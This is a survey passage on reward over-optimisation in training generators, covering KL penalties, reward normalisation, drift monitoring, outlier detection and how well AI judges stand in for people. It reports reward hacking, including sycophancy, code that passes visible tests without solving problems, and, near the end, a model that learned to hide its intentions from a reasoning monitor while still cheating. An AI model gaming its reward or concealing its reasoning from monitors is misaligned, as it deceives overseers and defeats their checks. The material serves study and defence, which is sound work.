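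When people judged images for 398 prompts in two checks, the selected images were correct less often than the tuned model's, by 5.5 and 6.5 percentage points. The two methods were about equal on the four fifths of prompts that didn't specify a position (such as one object left of another). On the rest, a person looking through eight untuned images found a correct one for only 52% of prompts, while a single tuned image was correct for 92%. Selection therefore works well only where the generator already succeeds fairly often. It also uses about 16 times as much compute per prompt, so tuning would save enough to offset 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts.

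The equivalent in training is early stopping, or keeping a checkpoint from before the outputs deteriorate. It saves compute, but the reward keeps rising, so it doesn't indicate when to stop. Someone has to inspect outputs or track another score, and the right time to stop varies between runs. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), three runs of one method with different random seeds stopped after 20, 30 and 41 minutes.

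A little human evidence supports early stopping. In the DiCO study, people chose an early-stopped captioner's output over DiCO's in more than 40% of comparisons, but they didn't see captions from later in the same run. Early stopping also loses any real improvement that longer training would have brought.

### Staying near the starting model

A KL penalty lets training continue but charges for distance from the starting model. The objective, which DiCO also starts from, is

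maximise: average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

Here π is the current model, π₀ the starting model and β the penalty weight. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence. If training reaches the optimum, each output's probability is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose a captioner writes only two captions for a photograph. It writes a clean one 99% of the time, with a reward of 0.75, and one ending in stray words 1% of the time, with a reward of 0.85. The penalty weight determines which one the trained model writes more often.

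| β | Factor favouring the stray words, exp(0.10/β) | Final probability of the stray words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The penalty depends only on how rare an output was at the start, so it would hold back an unusually good caption as strongly as an equally rare bad one. Only the ratio r/β matters in this formula, so a β copied from a paper with a differently scaled reward may make the penalty far too weak or too strong.

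Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Flow-GRPO*, 2025) tested the penalty on the same Stable Diffusion model that Bhatnagar later used. With a suitable β, training took longer but reached the same high reward as without the penalty, and it preserved image quality. They conclude that the penalty does more than early stopping would. When they trained on PickScore without the penalty, image quality held up, but the images for a given prompt became much less varied.

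That evidence on quality came from automatic metrics. Human judges in Bhatnagar's study later confirmed that the tuned model draws more correct images, but they didn't compare versions trained with and without the penalty. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) likewise reports that a KL penalty improved most of the rewards the model wasn't trained on, again without human judges.

The penalty can also hold back real progress, since the starting model is imperfect. *iADD* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced reward exploitation but did not match the paper's own method without the penalty. One response is to reset the reference π₀ to the current model periodically. In the gradient regularization paper, resets with a β of 0.3 reached about the same training reward as a single run with a β of 0.06, and a clearly higher gold reward. But when the researchers stopped runs early and compared win rates, resets beat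 the ordinary penalty with only one of three random seeds.

A fair comparison of methods for limiting drift uses models with equal rewards, as in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026). Otherwise, a method that only slows training will look safer.

An older alternative for image generators, now mainly of historical interest, changes the training process. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suspected that the model overfits to early training experience. Their method, TDPO-R, trains a small network, the critic, to predict the finished image's score from the unfinished image at each denoising step. The reward for each step is the actual score minus that prediction, whereas DDPO gives every step the same reward.

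TDPO-R also periodically resets the critic's active neurons, the ones that respond to its inputs. To the researchers' surprise, resetting the inactive ones instead made over-optimisation worse. When they trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on an aesthetic score, resetting active neurons preserved ImageReward's scores better than a KL penalty did. The evidence is limited to other reward models' scores and sample pictures, with no human ratings. The resets also don't correct the reward's own errors, so a generator can still learn to exploit them.

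### Why a small KL divergence is no guarantee

KL divergence is an average, so a generator can stay close to its starting model overall and still produce something terrible now and then. Kwa and colleagues consider a model that behaves as before except that, a fraction α of the time, it produces one particular output. If the starting model produces that output with a much smaller probability q, then

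KL ≈ α log(α / q)

Suppose the starting model writes a certain string once in a billion outputs and the optimised model writes it once in a hundred. The KL divergence between them can be as low as about 0.15, which is less than best-of-2 selection produces. If the metric wrongly scores that string 1,000 points above normal, the average score rises by 10 while 99% of outputs are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the metric's errors are heavy-tailed, the average score can rise without limit even as the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

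They did not find this in practice. The best string they found for one reward model scored only about 2 points above the chat model's average. The chat model was also so unlikely to write that string that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13. Capping the reward rules out this particular failure, and cosine similarity already has a maximum of 1.

A more ordinary danger is that optimisation makes a bad output more frequent when the starting model already produces it fairly often, because the increase incurs little penalty. A model trained to translate into Chinese is an extreme example.

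### When one reward dominates the sum

Adding a second reward can correct a known flaw in the first, as the grammar reward, ArtifactReward and WALAR did, and the translation ensemble did something similar for selection. But a plain sum gives more influence to whichever reward varies more. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows this for GRPO, which sums the rewards before computing each output's advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the summed reward. For example, when readability scores have three times the standard deviation of BLEURT scores, the correlations are 0.95 for readability and 0.32 for BLEURT.

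In one experiment, small language models were trained to translate from English into Japanese, using BLEURT to score accuracy and a formula to score Japanese readability. Given a sentence about technology and working from home, one model trained with GRPO produced simpler English instead of Japanese. This output scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, a total of 1.56, while a real Japanese translation scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09.

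MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group of outputs before adding them:

A_g = Σᵢ (Rᵢ(g) − mean(Rᵢ)) / std(Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ(g) is output g's score on reward i. Two uncorrelated rewards now each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their original scales.

The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B, trained to translate into Chinese using BLEURT and a readability score. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each model's translations beat the untrained model's. For the last two columns, the researchers added a large penalty for output in the wrong language.

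| Training | Non-Chinese output | Win rate | Non-Chinese output, with penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | – | 14.7% | – |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

All of these runs already had a KL penalty, but it didn't prevent the switch away from Chinese, probably because the switch can require little divergence. Raising the share of non-Chinese output from 14.7% to 68.7% can take a KL divergence of as little as 0.75, slightly less than best-of-5 selection produces.

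Normalisation removed much of the wrong-language output, but the language penalty removed more, and with the penalty in place GRPO did nearly as well as MO-GRPO. A developer who knows of a loophole should therefore close it directly. Normalisation is more useful against loopholes that nobody has noticed yet, although it only reduces the reward for exploiting them.

One result is hard to interpret because no people judged these translations. For Qwen's translations into Japanese, MO-GRPO left BLEURT at 0.67 and raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model 88.8% of the time. Normalisation gives every reward equal influence, so a reward that varies mostly through noise counts as much as a reliable one. Ichihara and colleagues suggest weighting the rewards but leave the choice of weights to later work.

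Developers can combine normalisation with a KL penalty. *GDPO* (2026) uses the same per-reward normalisation and rescales the total so that it doesn't grow with the number of rewards. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) added a moderate KL penalty to GDPO for an image generator. The penalty reduced early hacking of secondary rewards such as PickScore and improved the final score on the main benchmark, but this evidence too comes from automatic metrics.

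### A separate target for each prompt

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, attribute reward hacking in image generators partly to using the same target score for every prompt. A typical loss is C minus the weighted sum of the rewards, where the constant C is the target. Some prompts allow much higher scores than others, so the generator can approach the target on the harder ones only by exploiting the reward. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, so the practical problem is that this loss keeps pushing the score up after an image is already about as good as its prompt allows.

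Their method sets targets from images that the generator can already make:

1. Generate 50 images for each prompt and score them with several reward models.
2. Keep the Pareto frontier, the images that no other image dominates. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. An image scoring 0.7 and 0.8 on two rewards dominates one scoring 0.6 and 0.6, but not one scoring 0.9 and 0.5.
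3. During training, move the scores of dominated images towards the frontier, using optimal transport to find the cheapest overall matching between the two sets.

GPT-4o also checks images at intervals for early signs of collapse. Its judgements matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples. If it detects these signs, the system drops the responsible reward model and returns to an earlier checkpoint. Training then continues on the stronger rewards, with a frontier that the system updates from new images.

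Ten annotators confirmed a benefit when they compared images for 300 prompts on faithfulness to the prompt and visual appeal. The new method won 76% of comparisons with the untuned generator and 80% with a model trained on a weighted sum of four rewards. It won only 61% against a model trained on HP alone, the reward that best predicted human preferences. Choosing a good reward may therefore account for much of the gain.

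The annotators also preferred the new method to two simpler versions that set per-prompt targets without optimal transport, in 69% and 73% of comparisons. They didn't compare those versions directly with a model trained towards a global target, so it is unclear how much the per-prompt targets contribute on their own. By automatic scores, only 17% of the new method's images beat the untuned generator's on all four rewards. Because the frontier consists of reward scores, a flawed image that every reward model overrates can become a target.

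### Retraining the reward on new outputs

A reward model trained on the generator's initial outputs becomes less reliable as the generator changes. Retraining it on current outputs addresses this. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the process four times with a small language model, each time collecting new preferences, retraining the reward model and optimising the generator again.

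Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most versions the gains faded after three rounds. Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting the generator from its original weights each round was safest, because generators carried over from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. A larger reward model supplied the preferences, so these results don't show whether people would have seen the same improvement.

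In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to translating informal Chinese video subtitles into English. Their first reward model was 99.5% accurate at telling GPT-4o's translations from those of Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve. Training with this reward model still failed, as the translator began adding content that wasn't in the source, and the reward kept rising after GPT-4o's scores for its translations had started to fall.

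RIVAL alternates between two steps:

1. Freeze the translator, collect its current translations and train the reward model to widen the score gap between GPT-4o's translations and these. Some translations from earlier rounds stay in the training data.
2. Freeze the reward model and train the translator with GRPO to raise its score.

GPT-4o gave the original translator 3.13 on a scale from 1 to 4, and an ordinarily fine-tuned version 3.46. RIVAL scored 3.26 before the first retraining of the reward, 3.68 after it and 3.53 after the second. The CometKiwi score kept rising in that last round, from 66.3 to 66.5, so a developer who relied only on CometKiwi would have kept the model GPT-4o rated lower.

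The researchers attribute the decline to a reward that leaves the translator too much freedom. For news translation, they also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. English–Chinese BLEU then rose in every round and reached 39.4, compared with 38.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. Without the BLEU prediction, it rose from 31.5 to 33.3 in the first round, then fell to 30.1 over the next two. The new reward did not prevent losses in other languages. English–German BLEU fell from 27.2 to 25.3, though ordinary fine-tuning reduced it further, to 22.2.

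Most of the evidence for RIVAL on subtitles comes from GPT-4o's scores, and GPT-4o also wrote the translations that the reward model learned to favour. Three people rated some translations, but only to check GPT-4o's scoring. The reward model is always trained to treat GPT-4o's version as better. That will sometimes be wrong as the translator improves, and further rounds may teach the translator to imitate GPT-4o's style instead of translating more accurately.

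## Detecting drift from scores and outputs

Methods for limiting drift rarely remove it, and a metric related to the reward can miss what remains. The developer therefore has to monitor the run, and should decide before it starts which signs would justify pausing it.

### A monitoring procedure

The developer sets aside a few hundred inputs that play no part in training and saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. At each checkpoint, the current model generates an output for every one of these inputs. The developer then does the following:

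1. Log the average training metric.
2. Log at least one held-out metric of a different kind. If the training metric compares embeddings, this could be a word-overlap score, or the share of questions about the input that a language model can answer from the output.
3. Run simple rule checks on length, repeated phrases, language, text copied from the input, and identical outputs for different inputs. For images or speech, colour saturation or signal distortion can play the same role.
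4. Measure how many outputs are outliers compared with the starting model's.
5. Read the outputs for the same 50 inputs each time, plus a few of the outputs whose scores have risen most.
6. Ask human judges to compare checkpoints when the chosen warning signs appear.

Generating the starting model's outputs twice with different random seeds helps to set the thresholds, because it shows how much each number varies when nothing has changed. A change should be clearly larger than this variation to count as a warning sign. The same procedure applies to best-of-n selection, with increasing values of n in place of checkpoints.

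### From a checkpoint table to a decision

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a captioning model to maximise CLIPScore. The held-out metric is the share of questions about each photograph that a language model answers correctly from the caption alone.

| Step | CLIPScore | Questions answered | CIDEr | Words per caption | Captions repeating a phrase | Outliers | Faulty captions among the 50 |
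|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 52% | 110 | 10 | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 500 | 0.78 | 55% | 105 | 11 | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 58% | 97 | 13 | 1% | 1% | 2 |
| 1,500 | 0.82 | 58% | 88 | 14 | 3% | 2% | 3 |
| 2,000 | 0.84 | 56% | 61 | 19 | 9% | 6% | 11 |

The developer has decided to pause if two of these four signs appear at one checkpoint:

- CLIPScore rises but the question score does not.
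- More than 5% of captions repeat a phrase.
- More than 3% of captions are outliers.
- More than 5 of the 50 captions are faulty.

CIDEr is not on the list because it also falls when captions become more detailed. It fell from the first checkpoint onwards, and stopping then would have meant missing a real improvement.

At step 1,500 the question score stops rising, but this is only one of the four signs, so the developer continues training. At step 2,000 all four signs appear, so the developer pauses training and asks people to compare captions for 200 photographs. They prefer the step 1,000 caption to the starting model's for 122 photographs, the step 1,500 caption to the step 1,000 one for 104, and the step 2,000 caption to the step 1,500 one for only 76.

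The developer stops the run and keeps the checkpoint from step 1,000, because people saw no clear difference between steps 1,000 and 1,500 and the later captions repeat themselves more. CLIPScore rose by 0.02 at every checkpoint, so the developer could not have used it to tell the useful steps from the harmful ones.

### Failures that averages hide

An average score can stay level while some outputs get much worse, so Abahana (2026) compared checkpoints prompt by prompt in *When RLHF Fails*. The study used 64 prompts and chat models about the size of GPT-2. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

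When asked about tax software, the earlier answer named the real products H&R Block and TurboTax, while the later one recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, but the judges' ratings fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4. In 3 of 12 training set-ups, the combination of a rising reward and a falling rating from the main judge appeared on individual prompts but never in the averages.

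However, some prompts will show this pattern by chance. The table counts the changes between checkpoints in the run with the most apparent hacking. In another 136 cases, at least one of the two scores did not change.

| Reward | Main judge | Abahana's label | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | 27 |
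| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |

If the reward and the judge moved at random, each row would have about 30 cases, which is not far from the observed counts. The 37 cases of apparent hacking are therefore weak evidence of reward hacking in this run. The result also depends on the minimum change counted. Across all runs, ignoring changes of less than 0.2 points cut the apparent hacking cases from 127 to 86, and the cases visible in the averages from 4 to none.

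A developer should count the outputs where the training metric rises and the held-out metric falls, and compare that count with the number where the opposite happens. Noise produces similar numbers of both, but exploiting the training metric should produce many more of the first kind.

Abahana also trained a model to predict future hacking from features such as current scores, answer length and KL divergence. The model ranked a case that led to hacking above one that did not 82% of the time. At the chosen threshold it caught 79% of the hacking cases, but five out of six alarms were false. Some of its success may be due to noise, because the strongest predictor was a high current rating from the main judge, and unusually high ratings tend to fall next time whatever the cause. The same prompts could also appear in both the training and test data. Such a model could help to choose which outputs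 people should read first, but it should not stop a run by itself.

### How one metric inflates another

The choice of held-out metric matters because related metrics make related mistakes. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, give a formal definition of this problem, metric interference, in translation. A metric M normally scores an output h(x) using the source x and a reference r:

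score = M(x, h(x), r)

Under interference, the output itself depends on a metric M′:

score = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

M′ may be M itself or another metric that shares errors with it. Interference is direct when M′ is used to choose the output, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when M′ affects the generator's weights, through tuning or the selection of training data.

Testing with a different metric works only if the two metrics share nothing except their agreement with people. Neural translation metrics often learn from similar human ratings and have similar architectures, so they can share errors. In these experiments, COMET and BLEURT scores for individual translations had a correlation of 0.75. Some of that correlation must come from real differences in translation quality, so a high correlation alone doesn't prove that two metrics share errors.

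Pombal and colleagues found weaker effects when a metric only filtered training data. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 80,000 translations chosen from 10 million. Each filtering metric tended to give higher scores to the model trained on its own selection, but filtering with CometKiwi improved scores on every metric in every language pair, including BLEU and chrF. The improvement is therefore probably real, although the scores can't be used to determine which filter was best.

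The metrics disagreed more under MBR decoding. For English–Chinese, selecting among 20 candidates with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 and improved CometKiwi and MetricX, but BLEURT fell from 72.9 to 72.6 and chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. Similarly, in Chinese–English translation, selecting with either of two language-model judges raised both judges' scores but lowered COMET and chrF.

To explain the averages, the researchers compared an ordinary improvement with one driven by selection. For the ordinary improvement, they replaced a 7-billion-parameter translation model with its 70-billion-parameter version, using greedy decoding for both. COMET and chrF scores changed in the same direction for more than 70% of the translations.

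The other comparison kept the smaller model and replaced greedy decoding with MBR decoding by COMET. The two metrics agreed on about 63% of translations, only somewhat fewer than before. On about 33%, COMET rose while chrF fell, and all other cases made up the remaining 4% or so. COMET therefore rose in almost all of the disagreements, which is the imbalance that exploiting COMET should produce.

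COMET's scores had also shifted upwards overall, with translations whose chrF did not change gaining almost 2 points on average. A published conversion for ordinary systems equates a gain of that size with a 95% chance that people prefer the new system, but it assumes that nobody has selected translations with COMET. Selecting with BLEURT instead distorted the relationship between COMET and chrF in a similar but weaker way, so a developer who selected with BLEURT and checked with COMET would still get inflated scores.

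Disagreement between COMET and chrF could mean that chrF is wrong, so the researchers repeated the comparison with human scores from the 2024 WMT campaign. They compared two English–Chinese systems against the same four others. One was GPT-4, which people rated best, and the other used MBR decoding with COMET. COMET again rated the MBR system more favourably than people did.

### Correcting the inflated score

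Pombal and colleagues use these distorted relationships to correct the score. Their method, MINTADJUST, starts with translations that no metric has selected. It trains a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict each translation's COMET score from other metrics:

adjusted COMET = f(chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET, MetricX)

It then applies f to the translations that COMET selected. If one of these has a COMET score of 0.90, but unselected translations with the same four other scores usually get about 0.86 from COMET, its adjusted score is 0.86. The method needs no human judgements, but selection with COMET also inflates some of the other scores, so the correction is likely to be incomplete.

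It was tested on 11 language pairs from WMT 2024. One system, Tower-v2, used MBR decoding with COMET and came first in every language pair by the automatic metrics, but not by human judgement. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy against the human rankings for pairs of systems that include Tower-v2. The last column covers only the pairs that match Tower-v2 with the strongest competitors.

| Metric | All pairs | Strongest competitors |
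|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MINTADJUST did no better than COMET across all pairs and only slightly better against the strongest competitors. Switching from COMET to another neural metric, which is the usual advice, made the rankings slightly worse. chrF is the metric least closely related to COMET, but also the least accurate. Against the strongest competitors, it did worse than a metric that favoured neither system, which would score at least 0.5. chrF can show that another metric has started to behave differently, but not which system is better.

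Other versions of MINTADJUST did better. The best used only reference-based metrics, learned from the translations of all the other systems, and reached 0.8656. Some of that advantage may be luck, because 18 versions were tested on the same human rankings. A simple average of the rescaled reference-based scores reached 0.8457, a good result for a method that needs no training.

### Counting outliers

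All of these checks compare one score with another. An outlier measure instead tests whether the outputs still resemble those of the starting model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose one based on InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

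Here X is the answers, S is their compressed representation, and Y is the human choice between them. The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The formula rewards a representation for predicting people's choices and penalises it for retaining anything else about the answers, with β setting the strength of the penalty.

The Mahalanobis outlier proportion is then calculated in four steps:

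1. Compute the representations of many answers from the starting model. Fit a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The covariance records how widely the answers spread in each direction.
2. For each answer s from the current model, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). This measures distance from the mean relative to the normal spread in that direction.
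3. Convert D² to a p-value, the chance that an answer from the starting model would be at least that far out. If the Gaussian fits, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the representation has numbers.
4. Count the share of answers with a p-value below 0.01.

Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated numbers with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer at (2, 0) has a D² of 4 and a p-value of 0.14, so it is fairly ordinary. An answer at (0, 0.5) is closer to the mean in straight-line distance, but its D² is 25 and its p-value is about 0.000004, because answers almost never vary that much in the second number.

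About 1% of the starting model's own answers should fall below 0.01. In a sample of 1,000, that is about 10 answers, and the probability of getting 20 or more by chance is below 1%. But the 1% depends on how well the Gaussian fits. Miao and colleagues remove extreme answers from the starting sample before fitting it, which narrows the estimated spread and can cause more than 1% of ordinary answers to fall below 0.01. A safer baseline is the share measured on a fresh batch of the starting model's answers.

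The tests covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked if they were excessively cautious, off target, or wordy and repetitive. Hacked answers consistently had much larger Mahalanobis distances than normal ones. During training with an ordinary reward model, the proportion of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. On the one model and dataset used to compare distance measures, straight-line distance and cosine distance did not separate hacked answers from normal ones.

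The measure also depends on InfoRM. In an ordinary reward model's representations, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. A developer who wants to use CLIP embeddings instead should first check that deliberately damaged captions show up as outliers.

Even with InfoRM, an outlier is only an unusual answer, and it could be an unusually good one. The measure can also miss a fault that was already common before training. For example, LLaMAX sometimes translated into the wrong language before it was trained on MetricX, so such translations might look fairly normal under a Gaussian fitted to its early outputs.

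Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a penalty during training. The outlier proportion then stays low, but this is weak evidence of success because the training directly lowers it. Comparisons judged by GPT-4 are a better check. On one set of prompts about harmful requests, GPT-4 rated the Llama 2 model trained with the penalty better than the one trained without it in 39% of comparisons and worse in 16%, with the rest ties.

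### Testing the reward and training a detector

A developer can also test whether the reward still tracks quality. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe Evaluator Stress Tests, which make controlled changes to a model's outputs during training and score them again. Some changes affect only the formatting, while others damage the meaning. If the formatting changes affect the score a lot and the damage to meaning affects it little, the latest gains probably come from exploiting the reward. For captions, the developer could delete a stray ending such as "motion position area". If CLIPScore falls, the stray words were raising the score.

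To go beyond known faults, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one model to find exploits and another to detect them. The Hacker is a language model that learns to maximise

R + λ log A

with a KL penalty to keep its text plausible. R is the score from a fixed reward model, and A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuinely good. The weight λ controls how much the Hacker gains by avoiding detection. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal representation of the answer. It learns from answers that people preferred and from suspicious high-scoring answers by the Hacker.

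The researchers tested detection on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative answers, all with rewards above 0.85. The reward model scored the two groups almost the same, averaging 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploitative ones. The Auditor averaged 0.89 and 0.21, and GPT-4, which could read only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. The genuine answers came from the same collection as the Auditor's training examples, which may have made its task easier.

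The table gives the error rates for high-reward answers in three kinds of hacking. Sycophancy means agreeing with the user even when this makes the answer less accurate, and code gaming means passing the visible tests without solving the problem.

| Kind of hacking | Genuine answers flagged | Exploits missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| Excess length | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Code gaming | 5.6% | 5.2% |

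The Auditor did less well on a broader measure. Its average AUC, the chance that it ranks a genuine answer above an exploit, was 0.82. The error rates in the table imply an AUC of at least 0.85 for each kind, so they probably come from an easier set of answers.

Detection also got worse on unfamiliar exploits. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected excess length, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 when code gaming was involved in training or testing but not both. The method also needs access to the reward model's internal representations, and the reward model must stay fixed.

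Beigi and colleagues then used the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, this cut code gaming from 56.9% under ordinary reinforcement learning to 18.4%. The rate before training was 3.8%, so the method still failed to prevent many exploits.

### False and missed alarms

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are exploits and a detector has the code-gaming error rates in the table. The detector catches about 19 exploits but also flags about 55 genuine outputs, so roughly three quarters of its alarms are false. A rise in the number of flagged outputs from one checkpoint to the next is more informative than any single flag.

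A held-out metric can also fall when outputs improve. chrF typically drops when a neural metric selects translations. This happened in the early studies, where people preferred the selected translations, and in the later tests by Kovacs and colleagues, where they generally did not. A drop in chrF therefore shows that the wording has moved away from the reference, but people still need to judge whether the translation is better.

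Missed alarms are harder to notice because every score looks good. Tower-v2 led the automatic rankings in all 11 language pairs, and other neural metrics have also agreed with one another while disagreeing with human raters. KL divergence can miss a problem too. Wang and colleagues point out that a change of tone that the reward model scores highly may barely affect it.

A monitor also becomes less reliable once it influences training. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and detected when the model cheated on programming tasks. When the monitor became part of the reward, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Choosing a checkpoint by a held-out metric is much weaker optimisation than training on the metric, but it still favours checkpoints that the metric overrates. A developer who turns a held-out metric into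 a penalty or a stopping rule therefore needs another metric for evaluation.

Requiring two warning signs before pausing, as in the captioning example, reduces false alarms but makes the developer more likely to miss real drift. It reduces false alarms less when the signs come from related metrics. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary round of human comparisons, while missed drift can lead to the release of a worse model. The developer should therefore schedule a few human comparisons at fixed points in the run, including one before release, even if no warning sign has appeared.

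## How reliable learned graders are as a check

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so many developers ask a language model or a vision-language model to make them instead. Several of the studies described so far did this, with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini as the judge. Three properties determine whether such a grader can stand in for people:

- **Agreement:** it reaches the same verdicts as people on ordinary outputs.
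- **Consistency:** its verdicts stay the same when the order of the outputs or some irrelevant wording changes.
- **Resistance:** its verdicts stay accurate on outputs optimised against a similar grader.

A grader can have any one of three properties without the others: agreement with human judgement, consistency, and resistance to exploitation by the generator. Most published tests measure agreement or consistency, but someone checking a tuned generator also needs resistance.

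### Agreement with people

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language-model judges from nine providers. On MT-Bench, which has 2,391 expert comparisons of chatbot answers, the judges picked the same answer as the experts 79% to 85% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa was much lower, at 0.38 to 0.51. Kappa corrects the observed agreement p_o for the agreement p_e expected by chance:

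κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Correcting for chance can't explain the whole gap, although the paper presents it as the cause. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The percentages leave out pairs that the experts called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably comes from judges failing to recognise ties. A grader that misses ties can score a tuned generator as improved where people see no difference.

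A judge's rank also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared language-model judges with human annotators who were given the same instructions. People rated 16 systems' answers to 46 open-ended writing questions in 10 languages. They also rated 17 systems' summaries of customer reviews in 12 languages, with 18 summaries per system in each language. The table shows how often a judge put two systems, or two outputs for the same input, in the same order as people did. The translation figures for systems use the soft version of pairwise accuracy.

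| Judge | Writing: systems | Writing: outputs | Summaries: systems | Summaries: outputs | Translation: systems | Translation: outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Command A | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

The larger judges ranked systems well but individual outputs poorly. To score well on individual outputs, a judge must also match ties, so a score of 0.5 is better than a coin toss. Even so, GPT-4.1 scored only 0.12 higher than Mistral 7B on individual pieces of writing, and Mistral 7B ranked systems barely better than chance. On summaries, GPT-4.1 gave perfect scores to almost everything that some models wrote. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the good system rankings may reflect superficial properties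 of the text.

The system rankings may also have been easy to get right, because people's average ratings for writing ranged from 4.27 to 6.13 out of 7. The best four systems were within 0.17 points of each other, which is more like the usual before-and-after comparison. These judges are several generations old, so a current model may do better, but a developer would need to test it on similarly close pairs.

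Agreement measured in English may not hold in other languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had models judge the same content in several languages and measured how consistent each model's verdicts were across those languages. The highest Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts, was 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.32 for grades.

Verdicts can agree and still be wrong. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), one judge had higher agreement but lower accuracy on one dataset (kappa 0.55, accuracy 56%) than on another (kappa 0.24, accuracy 74%). A survey of 33 papers, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), found that researchers often rely on a single judge and trust its verdicts too much.

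### When a small metric beats a large judge

The largest available model is not always the best grader, as Gehrmann showed in two cross-tests between metrics and reward models. In the first, described earlier, the small metric CometKiwi beat GPT-4o on translations into Chinese but not into English. The benchmark's developers hadn't tried any existing translation metric when they concluded that hard translations called for more sophisticated methods.

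The second test used 7,793 human-rated summaries from the SEAHORSE dataset. The task was to decide whether the source article supported each summary. A metric fine-tuned on SEAHORSE correlated at 0.59 with the human ratings. The prompted language models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with large reasoning budgets, reached at most 0.50.

The fine-tuned metric may lead partly because it learned the annotators' habits. The language models were right 70% to 74% of the time, and the human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so the labels may not allow much higher accuracy. The two reasoning models agreed with each other 89% of the time, more often than the human raters did. Both models may be responding to the same features of a text, so a second model's agreement is only weak evidence that the first is right.

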